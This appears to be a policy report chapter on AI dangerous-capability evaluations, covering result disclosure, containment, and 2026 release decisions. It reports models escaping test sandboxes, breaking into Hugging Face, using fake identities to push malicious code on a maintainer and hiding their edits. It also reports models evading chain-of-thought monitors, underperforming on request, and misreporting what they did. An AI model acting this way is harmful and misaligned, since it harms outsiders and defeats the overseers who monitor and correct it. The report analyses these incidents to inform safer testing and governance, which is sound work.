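If results can help attackers, perhaps developers should not run the tests at all. This is most plausible when a test would create dangerous information that nobody else is close to having. Bostrom similarly argues that a country far ahead in military research may be unwise to rush to the next weapon, because its secrets will leak and its rivals will get the weapon sooner. Biologists have made this argument too. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus, which raised fears about smallpox. Another group from the same institution replied that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment.

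Evaluations usually reveal capabilities that an AI model already has. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so whether or not the developer checks, and users may discover this after release.

The release example shows how harmful leaks would have to be to justify not testing. A perfect test was worth 1.9 units, all from the 2% of models that were dangerous. If only positive results are dangerous to leak, leaks would have to do an average of 95 units of harm per positive result to cancel that value, which is nearly as much harm as releasing the dangerous model. If one positive result in ten leaked and each leak did 50 units of harm, the average would be only 5 units.

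The case for not testing is stronger when the result is less useful. If a rival will soon catch up, an average of 35 units of harm from leaks is enough to cancel the test's value. If the developer will release the model regardless and warn no one, any risk of a leak makes testing worse than not testing. In most other cases, the developer should run the test and restrict who sees the results.

Different people need different parts of an evaluation result, and hardly anyone needs the harmful output itself. The public needs to know which capability the evaluators found, how strong it is, roughly how they tested it and what the developer will do about it. Hospitals need to know which of their systems are at risk. Outside evaluators need the test materials and the model's answers, under a confidentiality agreement, to check the developer's conclusion. Other developers need to know about risks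 that their own models may share, and Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that companies tell each other about these risks and their mitigations.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish note that for some ideas, telling one key researcher can bring almost all the benefit of sharing while avoiding most of the risk. This works if that researcher can write the fix, but the approach is less useful if thousands of hospitals each have to install it.

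Another option is to give defenders access to the model. Anthropic reorganised its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October 2026, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Defenders can use a model to look for flaws in their own software, but they still need the evaluators' results to know what attackers could do with the model.

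Before running a test, developers should decide who will see which results. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because attackers who see a public argument about whether to release something can infer that it is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

### What restriction costs

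Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available. The case closely resembles an evaluation that finds a dangerous capability nobody can mitigate. When other laboratories received the strain, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that withholding the sequence made the risk harder to assess. It would also have slowed work on a treatment if the original claim had been correct.

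Outsiders had similar trouble checking Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. Schneier objected that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. When Garrity checked the public records in September, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but the detailed ledger showed only 202.

The severity ratings were also disputed. Carlini and colleagues had reported that contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Garrity found that, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells competing information about flaws, so it isn't clear who is right. The hashes show that Anthropic has not changed a report, but not whether the report was correct.

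Restricting information also keeps it from people who could act on it. In 2011, a US advisory board recommended against publishing two studies of how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Opponents of publication feared misuse, but supporters argued that health workers needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses.

Project Glasswing had the same problem. Its partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements, which some had requested. Anthropic later let them share what they found, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left most of them out.

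Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on how well people can protect themselves. Suppose evaluators find that a publicly available model can break into hospital networks. Without a warning, it will do 100 units of harm. Repairing every hospital's systems costs 1 unit. A private warning reaches half the hospitals without alerting attackers. Publication reaches all of them but also attracts more attackers, who would raise the harm by 30% if nobody made repairs. The table gives the total loss, including repairs.

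| | No warning | Private warning to half the hospitals | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs prevent 60% of the harm | 100 | 70.5 | 53 |
| Repairs prevent 20% of the harm | 100 | 90.5 | 105 |

If the repairs work well, publication is the best choice even though it helps attackers. On these figures, it beats the private warning once repairs prevent more than about 38% of the harm. If the repairs work badly, the private warning is best and publication is worse than silence.

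Software companies might write patches that protect hospitals within a year. Defenses against a new pathogen could take decades, so the developer may have to keep the details of an evaluation result secret indefinitely. The only way to check the result may then be to show it to government inspectors or a few vetted scientists.

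## Harm done by running the evaluation

Some medical tests injure people. A colonoscopy to look for bowel cancer occasionally tears the bowel, and a prostate biopsy can cause a serious infection. Doctors count these injuries against a screening programme because many of the people tested are healthy and would have been fine without the test. The injuries are even harder to justify when the disease has no treatment.

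Asking an AI model written questions is unlikely to injure anyone directly. Hacking tests are riskier because evaluators give the model tools, let it work by itself for a long time, and switch off the safeguards that normally stop it from attacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) that testing models this way without adequate protection could put critical systems at risk, and a year later this happened in one of its own tests.

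### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each run used a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from AISI's other systems, but the models could use the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that this was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time.

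In ten of the runs, models acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. The counts in the table come from AISI's *Incident Report*.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

These figures are a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one long effort in a single run, and models in later runs found and reused accounts left over from that run.

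In that run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm but admitted some attempts came close to succeeding and failed only because people were careful.

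AISI named several causes. The models kept searching for a way to finish a hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In other runs they had the instructions they needed and still broke the rules, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had opened the internet so that the models could download tools, and nobody had told them not to use it against outsiders. The general security monitoring that caught the problem was not designed to watch the test as it ran.

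AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and it acknowledged that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had some reasons to revisit it. In April, AISI had reported that a model in one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it. A week before the incident came to light, it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every few months, a risk judgement from the previous year may be out of date.

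AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block a model's actions during a run. It also redesigned its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task, and added extra checks that the intended solution works.

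AISI announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its evaluations. Demanding tests are running again. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models have beaten the hardest cyber range AISI has built. But for about two months, AISI could not use its riskiest tests to learn what new models could do.

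### Intrusions during company tests

OpenAI had a more serious incident earlier in the same month. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during an internal hacking test, several of its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual filters off. Unlike AISI, it had not given them internet access. They could install software only through an internal service, but they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and went looking for them there.

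OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that models had reached the internet through the same service in May, during training, and that one internal team had seen some of this. On 4 July the models' activity overloaded the service and it failed. The security team fixed the problems it knew about, and the hacking tests resumed before the people leading the response understood how badly containment had failed. By 8 July models had reached the internet again. Over the next few days they got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

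The incident also supports AISI's suspicion that nearly impossible tasks encourage this behaviour. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on an improvised message board during the intrusion.

Other intrusions resulted from simple mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic found one case from January only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had not included the relevant ones. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking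 during testing* (2026) describes a similar accident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators suspected the companies were showing off. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face incident, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days before OpenAI admitted involvement.

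The European Commission may investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. In October the Commission asked the companies for more detail, including whether the models had affected any organisations in the EU. It has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers accidents during testing.

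### Whether the incidents count against testing

In one respect, these harms are harder to excuse than those from medical tests. A colonoscopy patient agrees to the risk and may benefit from the result, but Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer bore the risk of someone else's research without agreeing to take part.

The tests also created some of the danger. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, so an ordinary customer's model would probably not have got as far. AISI similarly stresses that nobody can buy the models in the form it tested. That is less reassuring for Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to invited security partners without the filters on its public models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

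On the other hand, the incidents gave AISI its clearest case yet of a model trying to deceive real people without being prompted to. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. By the end of September AISI had a new simulated test for this behaviour, and GPT-6 Astra showed the behaviour more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

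Developers need this knowledge before they let models work unsupervised for customers. But it is a weak defence of how the original tests were run, because the researchers later observed much the same behaviour without involving outsiders. The real incident did show that Mythos 5 could also reason that real people were fake, which gives developers less reason to dismiss an attack in a simulation on the grounds that the model knew it was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

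A developer also can't avoid these accidents just by not testing. OpenAI's models first reached the internet during training, and a company that had never measured their hacking ability would have had less reason to guard against hacking. Only the risk that a test adds should count against running the test.

In the release example, a perfect test was worth 1.9 units to a developer that could withhold the model, and 0.7 if a rival would soon catch up. Suppose running the test with weak containment adds a 5% chance of an incident, while strong containment cuts that chance to 0.5% but lowers the test's value by 0.2 units. The table shows how much of the test's value remains if an incident does 20 or 200 units of harm.

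| Situation | Harm from an incident | Value with weak containment | Value with strong containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding works | 20 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Withholding works | 200 | −8.1 | 0.7 |
| A rival will soon catch up | 20 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| A rival will soon catch up | 200 | −9.3 | −0.5 |

A test is less valuable when the developer can do little with the result, so even a minor incident can make a weakly contained test not worth running. In the last row, the developer should not run the test even with strong containment. It could use a less risky test or improve the containment further.

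The developer may still underspend on containment, because outsiders suffer most of the harm. In the first row, strong containment costs 0.2 units and prevents 0.9 units of expected harm. If the developer bears only a tenth of that harm, containment saves it 0.09 units, so it has no financial reason to spend the 0.2.

Fines could correct this, which is an argument for the Commission's investigations. But regulators learned about most of these incidents from the companies' own disclosures, and a company that expects a fine for every accident it reports may not look as hard for them. Penalising weak containment and late reporting would be better than penalising testing or disclosure.

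### Containment before the test

Containing a test is itself a mitigation, because it lowers the expected harm from the model's capabilities. It does not make the model safe to release to customers, but it must be in place before the test runs. Detecting a dangerous capability may be worthwhile even when nobody knows how to fix the model, provided that the evaluators can keep the model from hurting people during the test.

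After its incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions against relying only on instructions or the model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting the model's permissions, using passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. AISI had not instructed its model not to attack outsiders. Such an instruction is worth including, but it can't be the main protection.

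A test environment needs more than one barrier. OpenAI's sandbox had a single narrow opening for installing software, and its models got through it. A second layer, such as live monitoring, could have limited the damage. Evaluators can keep monitoring on while they switch refusals and filters off, because a monitor that only watches for activity outside the test doesn't lower the model's score. Monitoring also shortens incidents. Models at OpenAI were online for 11 days before the alarm on 19 July, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case.

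Testing a model without internet access can understate what it can do, because a real attacker would have that access. The model might fail only because it couldn't download a tool it needed. CSIS accepts this drawback and argues that, after the recent failures, tests should not perfectly reproduce real systems.

In the release example, the loss is fairly small. If isolation lowered a test's sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the test would miss two more dangerous models in every 1,000, a loss of 0.19 units per model. Strong containment gains 0.7 units in the first row of the table, so it would still be worthwhile. Evaluators can also reduce the loss by putting the necessary tools inside the sandbox beforehand.

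Biology evaluations already give up some realism in the same way by using harmless materials, and nobody would propose using a real pathogen for a more accurate result.

Evaluators have to choose the containment before they know how capable the model is, which is what the test is meant to measure. Testing in stages partly solves this problem. Evaluators would first assume that the model is considerably better at hacking than the last one, and test it with no outside connection and few permissions. If those tests go as expected, they can add tools and access one at a time, and they should stop if the model does something the containment was not built for. OpenAI saw such behavior in early July, when its models' activity brought down the service, but it restarted the tests within days. AISI's two-month pause was the better response.

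## How developers have acted on results they could not fix

A developer gets nothing from a test if it ignores the result, no matter how safely the test ran. Developers' policies describe how they intend to respond, and by the end of 2026 there were also a few examples of what they had done when no adequate safeguard was ready.

### Evidence that a result changed a decision

The best evidence that a test result changed a developer's decision is that the developer stated a plan before the test and departed from it after the result. Suppose a company announces in March that it will release a model to everyone in May. In April it finds that the model can break into hospital networks, and in May it releases the model only to security staff. The result is the likely cause of the change, unless something else happened in April, such as a shortage of computers. If the company had announced no plan,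 it might have intended a limited release all along.

This standard misses some cases, because companies rarely publish release dates and a company may keep to its plan because it already included a response to a bad result. But without the standard, a company can describe almost any release as a cautious response to its tests.

The table sorts the main cases by what the developer did. (OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the extra safeguards Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 were earlier examples of caution.)

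| Outcome | Model | Plan before the result | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release in October | Less honest about its actions than the previous model, and more likely to exceed its instructions |
| Delayed | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Release the following week | None yet, because OpenAI wanted more time to test |
| Delayed and limited | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Launch in June | Strong at hacking, but below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold |
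| Limited | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None published | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software |
| Limited | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No date published | Reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking |
| Released anyway | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No date published | Harder to monitor than the previous model |

GPT-6 Astra appears twice because OpenAI restricted the model in response to one finding and released it despite another.

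### The model OpenAI withheld

The clearest case of a developer changing its plans is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it had got worse in two ways. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had scrapped the release.

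These faults are hard to train away without causing others. In *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says a model has to stay within its instructions but also avoid "laziness" when it meets an obstacle.

OpenAI changed its plan after getting the result, so the tests very probably caused the decision. However, the tests measured what the model tended to do, so they were not dangerous capability evaluations, and OpenAI did not cite any new ability to cause serious harm.

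The result was also unusually easy to act on, because the faults would have hurt OpenAI's own customers. A company that pays for an AI agent doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. A model that helps someone make a pathogen would mostly hurt people who are not customers, so a developer has less commercial reason to withhold it.

The delay was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, and has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so they went without only the improvements in the newer version. Withholding a model would be a much greater sacrifice for a company with nothing else to sell.

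In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily fix the underlying problem, so developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with the decision but noted that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders can therefore see that the result mattered to OpenAI, but they cannot tell whether withholding the model prevented any harm.

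### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had a result much closer to the case where no mitigation exists. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, most of them unpatched, and could turn some into working attacks. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block dangerous uses, and planned to develop them on a less capable model first.

Anthropic gave access to the model to a group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It said it did this so that defenders could fix their systems before models with similar abilities became common. Defenders could therefore act on the early warning, which patients often cannot do after a test for an untreatable disease.

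Anthropic had published no plan for a general release, so the evidence that the result changed its decision is weaker than for GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic normally sells new models to anyone, and its system card for Mythos Preview attributed the restriction largely to the model's hacking abilities. The card also said that Anthropic's safety policy had not required the restriction, so one of the best-known restrictions of a model did not come from an if-then commitment.

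Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for restricting access. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of computers may be unable to serve everyone. Scarcity also attracts attention, as Schneier suggested when he called the project a PR move. Restricting access also makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on the model's answers. These motives could have led to the same decision as safety concerns, and nobody outside the company can separate them. But the restriction did cost Anthropic ordinary sales of its best model.

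Anthropic continued to restrict later models in the series. On 1 September it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and reserved Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

### How OpenAI released a "Critical" model

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and released it less than a month after pausing on 7 August.

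OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, for internal use, the company had isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it, monitored everything it did, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. For public use, OpenAI had trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better and to refuse more requests from users the company had flagged as possibly high-risk.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the early access was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities. A few days would be enough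 to install existing patches, but few organisations could replace old software in that time.

The result changed OpenAI's internal work. Its effect on the release is harder to judge, because nobody outside the company knows when OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at the Critical level, so the release complied with it if the safeguards were good enough.

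The short interval has two possible explanations, and both could be true. OpenAI may have needed only to put known protections in place, in which case the finding sped up that work, as a positive result should. It may also have lowered its standard for adequate safeguards, since it began rewriting the framework during the same weeks. An outside evaluator with access to the model and the standard that applied on 7 August could have checked whether the safeguards met it.

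### A finding that did not stop a release

Developers can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to mention anything incriminating there. Astra could evade the monitors when researchers told it to underperform on tests, and sometimes while carrying out sabotage tasks.

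OpenAI had no fix for the evasion and released Astra anyway. Its reasons were fairly good. The evasion appeared mostly when researchers told the model to do it, and Astra behaved better than its predecessor in ordinary use. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside uses in which the model operates tools.

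But a drop in flags is less reassuring when the model has become better at hiding things. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* makes a similar point, that a model can behave better in alignment tests while becoming harder to monitor.

The finding also makes clean results in later hacking tests weaker evidence that a model cannot hack, because the model might be able to fail deliberately without anyone noticing. Astra underperformed on request, so this would become a problem only if models began doing it unprompted, but evaluators would then have trouble detecting it.

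### Delays before and after a test

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time, a week before its planned release. In *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, Somatirtha quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as wanting time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI delayed the model to get a result, so the case does not show a result changing a decision. The delay was still sensible, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. OpenAI then trained the most dangerous version it could, concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" threshold, and published the weights in August.

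OpenAI delayed the wider launch of GPT-5.6 after a request from the US government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government, citing security concerns, wanted the model offered at first only to partners it approved. Fortune (2026) reported a day later that the main model had not reached the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own tests, but OpenAI still held back the wider launch. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that this launch would follow on 9 July, about two weeks after the request became public.

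OpenAI's threshold alone would not have delayed GPT-5.6. Two months later, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had passed the threshold, and the staged release that followed lasted days. A company's threshold is therefore a poor guide to how long it will restrict a model.

### The commitment Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise under which finding a dangerous capability it could not mitigate would have been enough to trigger a pause. The company argued, in part, that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead, which could make the world less safe.

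The argument has some force, but in the release example, a rival close behind reduced the value of a perfect test without eliminating it. The rival weakens the case for an indefinite pause much more than the case for a delay of several months so that defenders can prepare.

When a company drops such a promise, outsiders also can no longer compare what it does with what it promised. If Anthropic now releases a dangerous model after long deliberation, nobody can easily tell whether the evaluation result affected the decision. The limited release of Mythos Preview two months later shows that a company can hold back without having promised to, though outsiders could not have relied on that in advance.

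### Models that stay inside the company

People may still use a model that is withheld from the public. For *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These sources said many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be safely released. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

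OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Employees who own shares, though, have a reason to keep such doubts to themselves, because they may lose money if releases slow down. The sources' account is good evidence of a serious disagreement inside both companies, but weaker evidence of how dangerous the models are.

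Some employees and researchers favour reserving future frontier models for internal use, which would keep the models away from ordinary criminals. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which unreleased models carried out. It would also mean that customers and independent researchers could not observe a company's use of its most capable systems.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, has argued that internal models often lack protections that public ones have. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Chan says that internal models have not necessarily had much safety testing and that running them with "cyber safeguards off" may have contributed to some recent incidents. Chan did not name a particular case.

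Switching off a model's safeguards for a test is not in itself negligent, but it becomes a problem if staff use that model for everyday work or if nothing else contains it. OpenAI's rule that Astra had to pass alignment tests before internal use partly addresses this problem. But Gioino also reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months. A developer therefore needs a response ready before it knows whether it will release anything.

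### How much these cases can support

Five of the six rows in the table concern OpenAI. OpenAI may change its plans more often than other companies, or it may only announce the changes more often. The record includes hardly anything from developers that publish little about their tests.

Most of the findings also come from the company that made the decision. A company can publicise a restriction that makes it look responsible, and has less reason to mention a model it released despite a bad result. It may also abandon a dangerous project without telling anyone, which would make developers look less responsible in the public record than they are. So the cases show that results sometimes change decisions, but not how often.

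### Whether evaluations need laws behind them

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues that evaluations do more harm than good. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Evaluations make people safer only if something stops a developer from deploying a model that does badly.
2. No law requires a developer to stop after such a result.
3. No outside evaluation has ever forced a company to act, and no model has been blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment.
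4. Evaluations therefore achieve little until such laws exist, and they take money and attention away from getting the laws passed.

The adviser also objects that evaluations let companies proceed until someone else demonstrates a danger, when the companies should have to prove that their work is safe. The adviser adds that outside evaluators are not really independent, because many of their staff have worked for the companies they evaluate, and because those companies control access to the models and may withdraw it from an evaluator that criticises them.

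The 2026 cases contradict part of premise 3. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, postponed GPT-5.6 and restricted GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI had also postponed its open-weight model earlier. But a narrower version of the premise mostly holds, because the companies themselves ran the decisive tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview. The delay to GPT-5.6 followed a government request, and no published outside result compelled it.

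Premise 1 is too strong. A result can help hospitals fix their software even if the developer ignores it, and a developer may withhold a model voluntarily, especially when releasing it would embarrass the company. The premise is much more plausible for a dangerous model that would also be very profitable.

Critics of the argument reply that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators' work helped pass them. They add that lawmakers can hardly require a test that nobody has invented. If so, evaluations and laws support each other, and premise 4 is wrong to treat them as rivals. Both sides could be right about different kinds of spending. Funding research on a better biology test may help a future regulator, while funding another small score on a familiar test probably helps very little.

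Regulation often starts with the public having to show that a product is dangerous, and the burden of proof moves to the makers later. In the United States, makers of new drugs did not have to show that they were safe until 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, or that they worked until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. AI regulation may develop in the same way, but evaluations are supposed to make it unnecessary to wait for a disaster.

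The worry about evaluators' independence is reasonable, though it applies to some more than others. The UK AI Security Institute published a detailed and unflattering account of Mythos 5, even though it depends on Anthropic for access to unreleased models. But the institute had to explain its own incident, so the account is imperfect evidence of whether it would volunteer such criticism. Guaranteeing access in law would help more than asking evaluators to risk losing it.

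### Whether ignored results make the next one weaker

Leicht argues that each time evaluators report something alarming and the developer releases the model anyway, people get more used to doing nothing. If the model then causes no obvious harm, opponents of regulation can cite that release against the next warning. Leicht's example is o1, which OpenAI released after worrying test results.

If evaluators think a current model is seriously dangerous, they should say plainly that the developer must not release it. If they are only worried about where the technology is heading, they should not present the result as an emergency. Leicht thinks the models of the time justified only the second concern. In that case, adding more tests to the release process could make matters worse, because companies would ignore more results.

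A run of releases without a disaster should change people's minds very little about whether an evaluator's alarms are right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the alarms are right, and that a correct alarm means a 2% chance of disaster for each model. Ten models are then released without a disaster. If the alarms were right, this would happen about 82% of the time, so the probability that they were right falls only from 50% to 45%. Leicht's argument depends on people reacting much more strongly than that, and they probably do.

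The 2026 record only partly fits Leicht's argument. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even after years in which models had been released despite worrying results. But it did so over the model's behaviour, and the same kind of behaviour had just caused trouble outside a laboratory in that summer's intrusions. GPT-6 Astra fits Leicht's prediction better. It was the first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, and it was on general sale within weeks. If nothing goes wrong, the next Critical finding will alarm fewer people, even if that model's safeguards are worse.

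Leicht wants evaluation results to come with recommendations, ranging from no release to release without limits. A neutral body could combine several groups' findings and decide what to recommend, so evaluators would not have to. Publishing the recommendations would also let outsiders see when a developer had gone against them.

### Firms that had to publish their hazards

US environmental law offers some evidence about what happens when companies must disclose a hazard but do not have to reduce it. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories had to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, but the inventory set no limit on the amounts.

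Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half in about a decade.

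It is not clear how much of that fall the inventory caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and some companies were already cutting pollution. Some of the decline may not have been real, because a factory had to report a chemical only if it used more than a threshold amount and could disappear from the figures by using slightly less. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If 40% of the national decline were also due to this, a reported fall of 45% would be a real fall of 27%.

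The evidence on drinking water is better because researchers had a comparison group. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any standards they had broken. Large suppliers had to mail it to every customer, while small ones could use cheaper methods, such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the mailing rule cut violations among larger suppliers by 30–44%, and more serious health violations by 40–57%.

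Large and small water suppliers may have differed in other ways that changed over the same years, and the one state studied may not be typical. Suppliers also had to meet legal standards already, so the reports added publicity to an existing duty. Still, differences between suppliers are unlikely to fully explain an effect this large.

These results suggest that publishing AI evaluations could make developers install protections that they already know how to build. Water suppliers could add treatment or repair a filter, and factories could often use less of a chemical. Disclosure can achieve less when nobody knows how to make a model safe, because the developer can then only withhold the model, limit it or pay for research.

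The publicity may also affect AI developers differently from water suppliers. A company may want an AI model because it is good at finding software flaws, so an alarming result can raise a developer's sales as well as its legal risk, whereas lead contamination does not help a supplier sell water. AI companies also choose many of their own tests and thresholds, while customers can compare water suppliers against the same standards.

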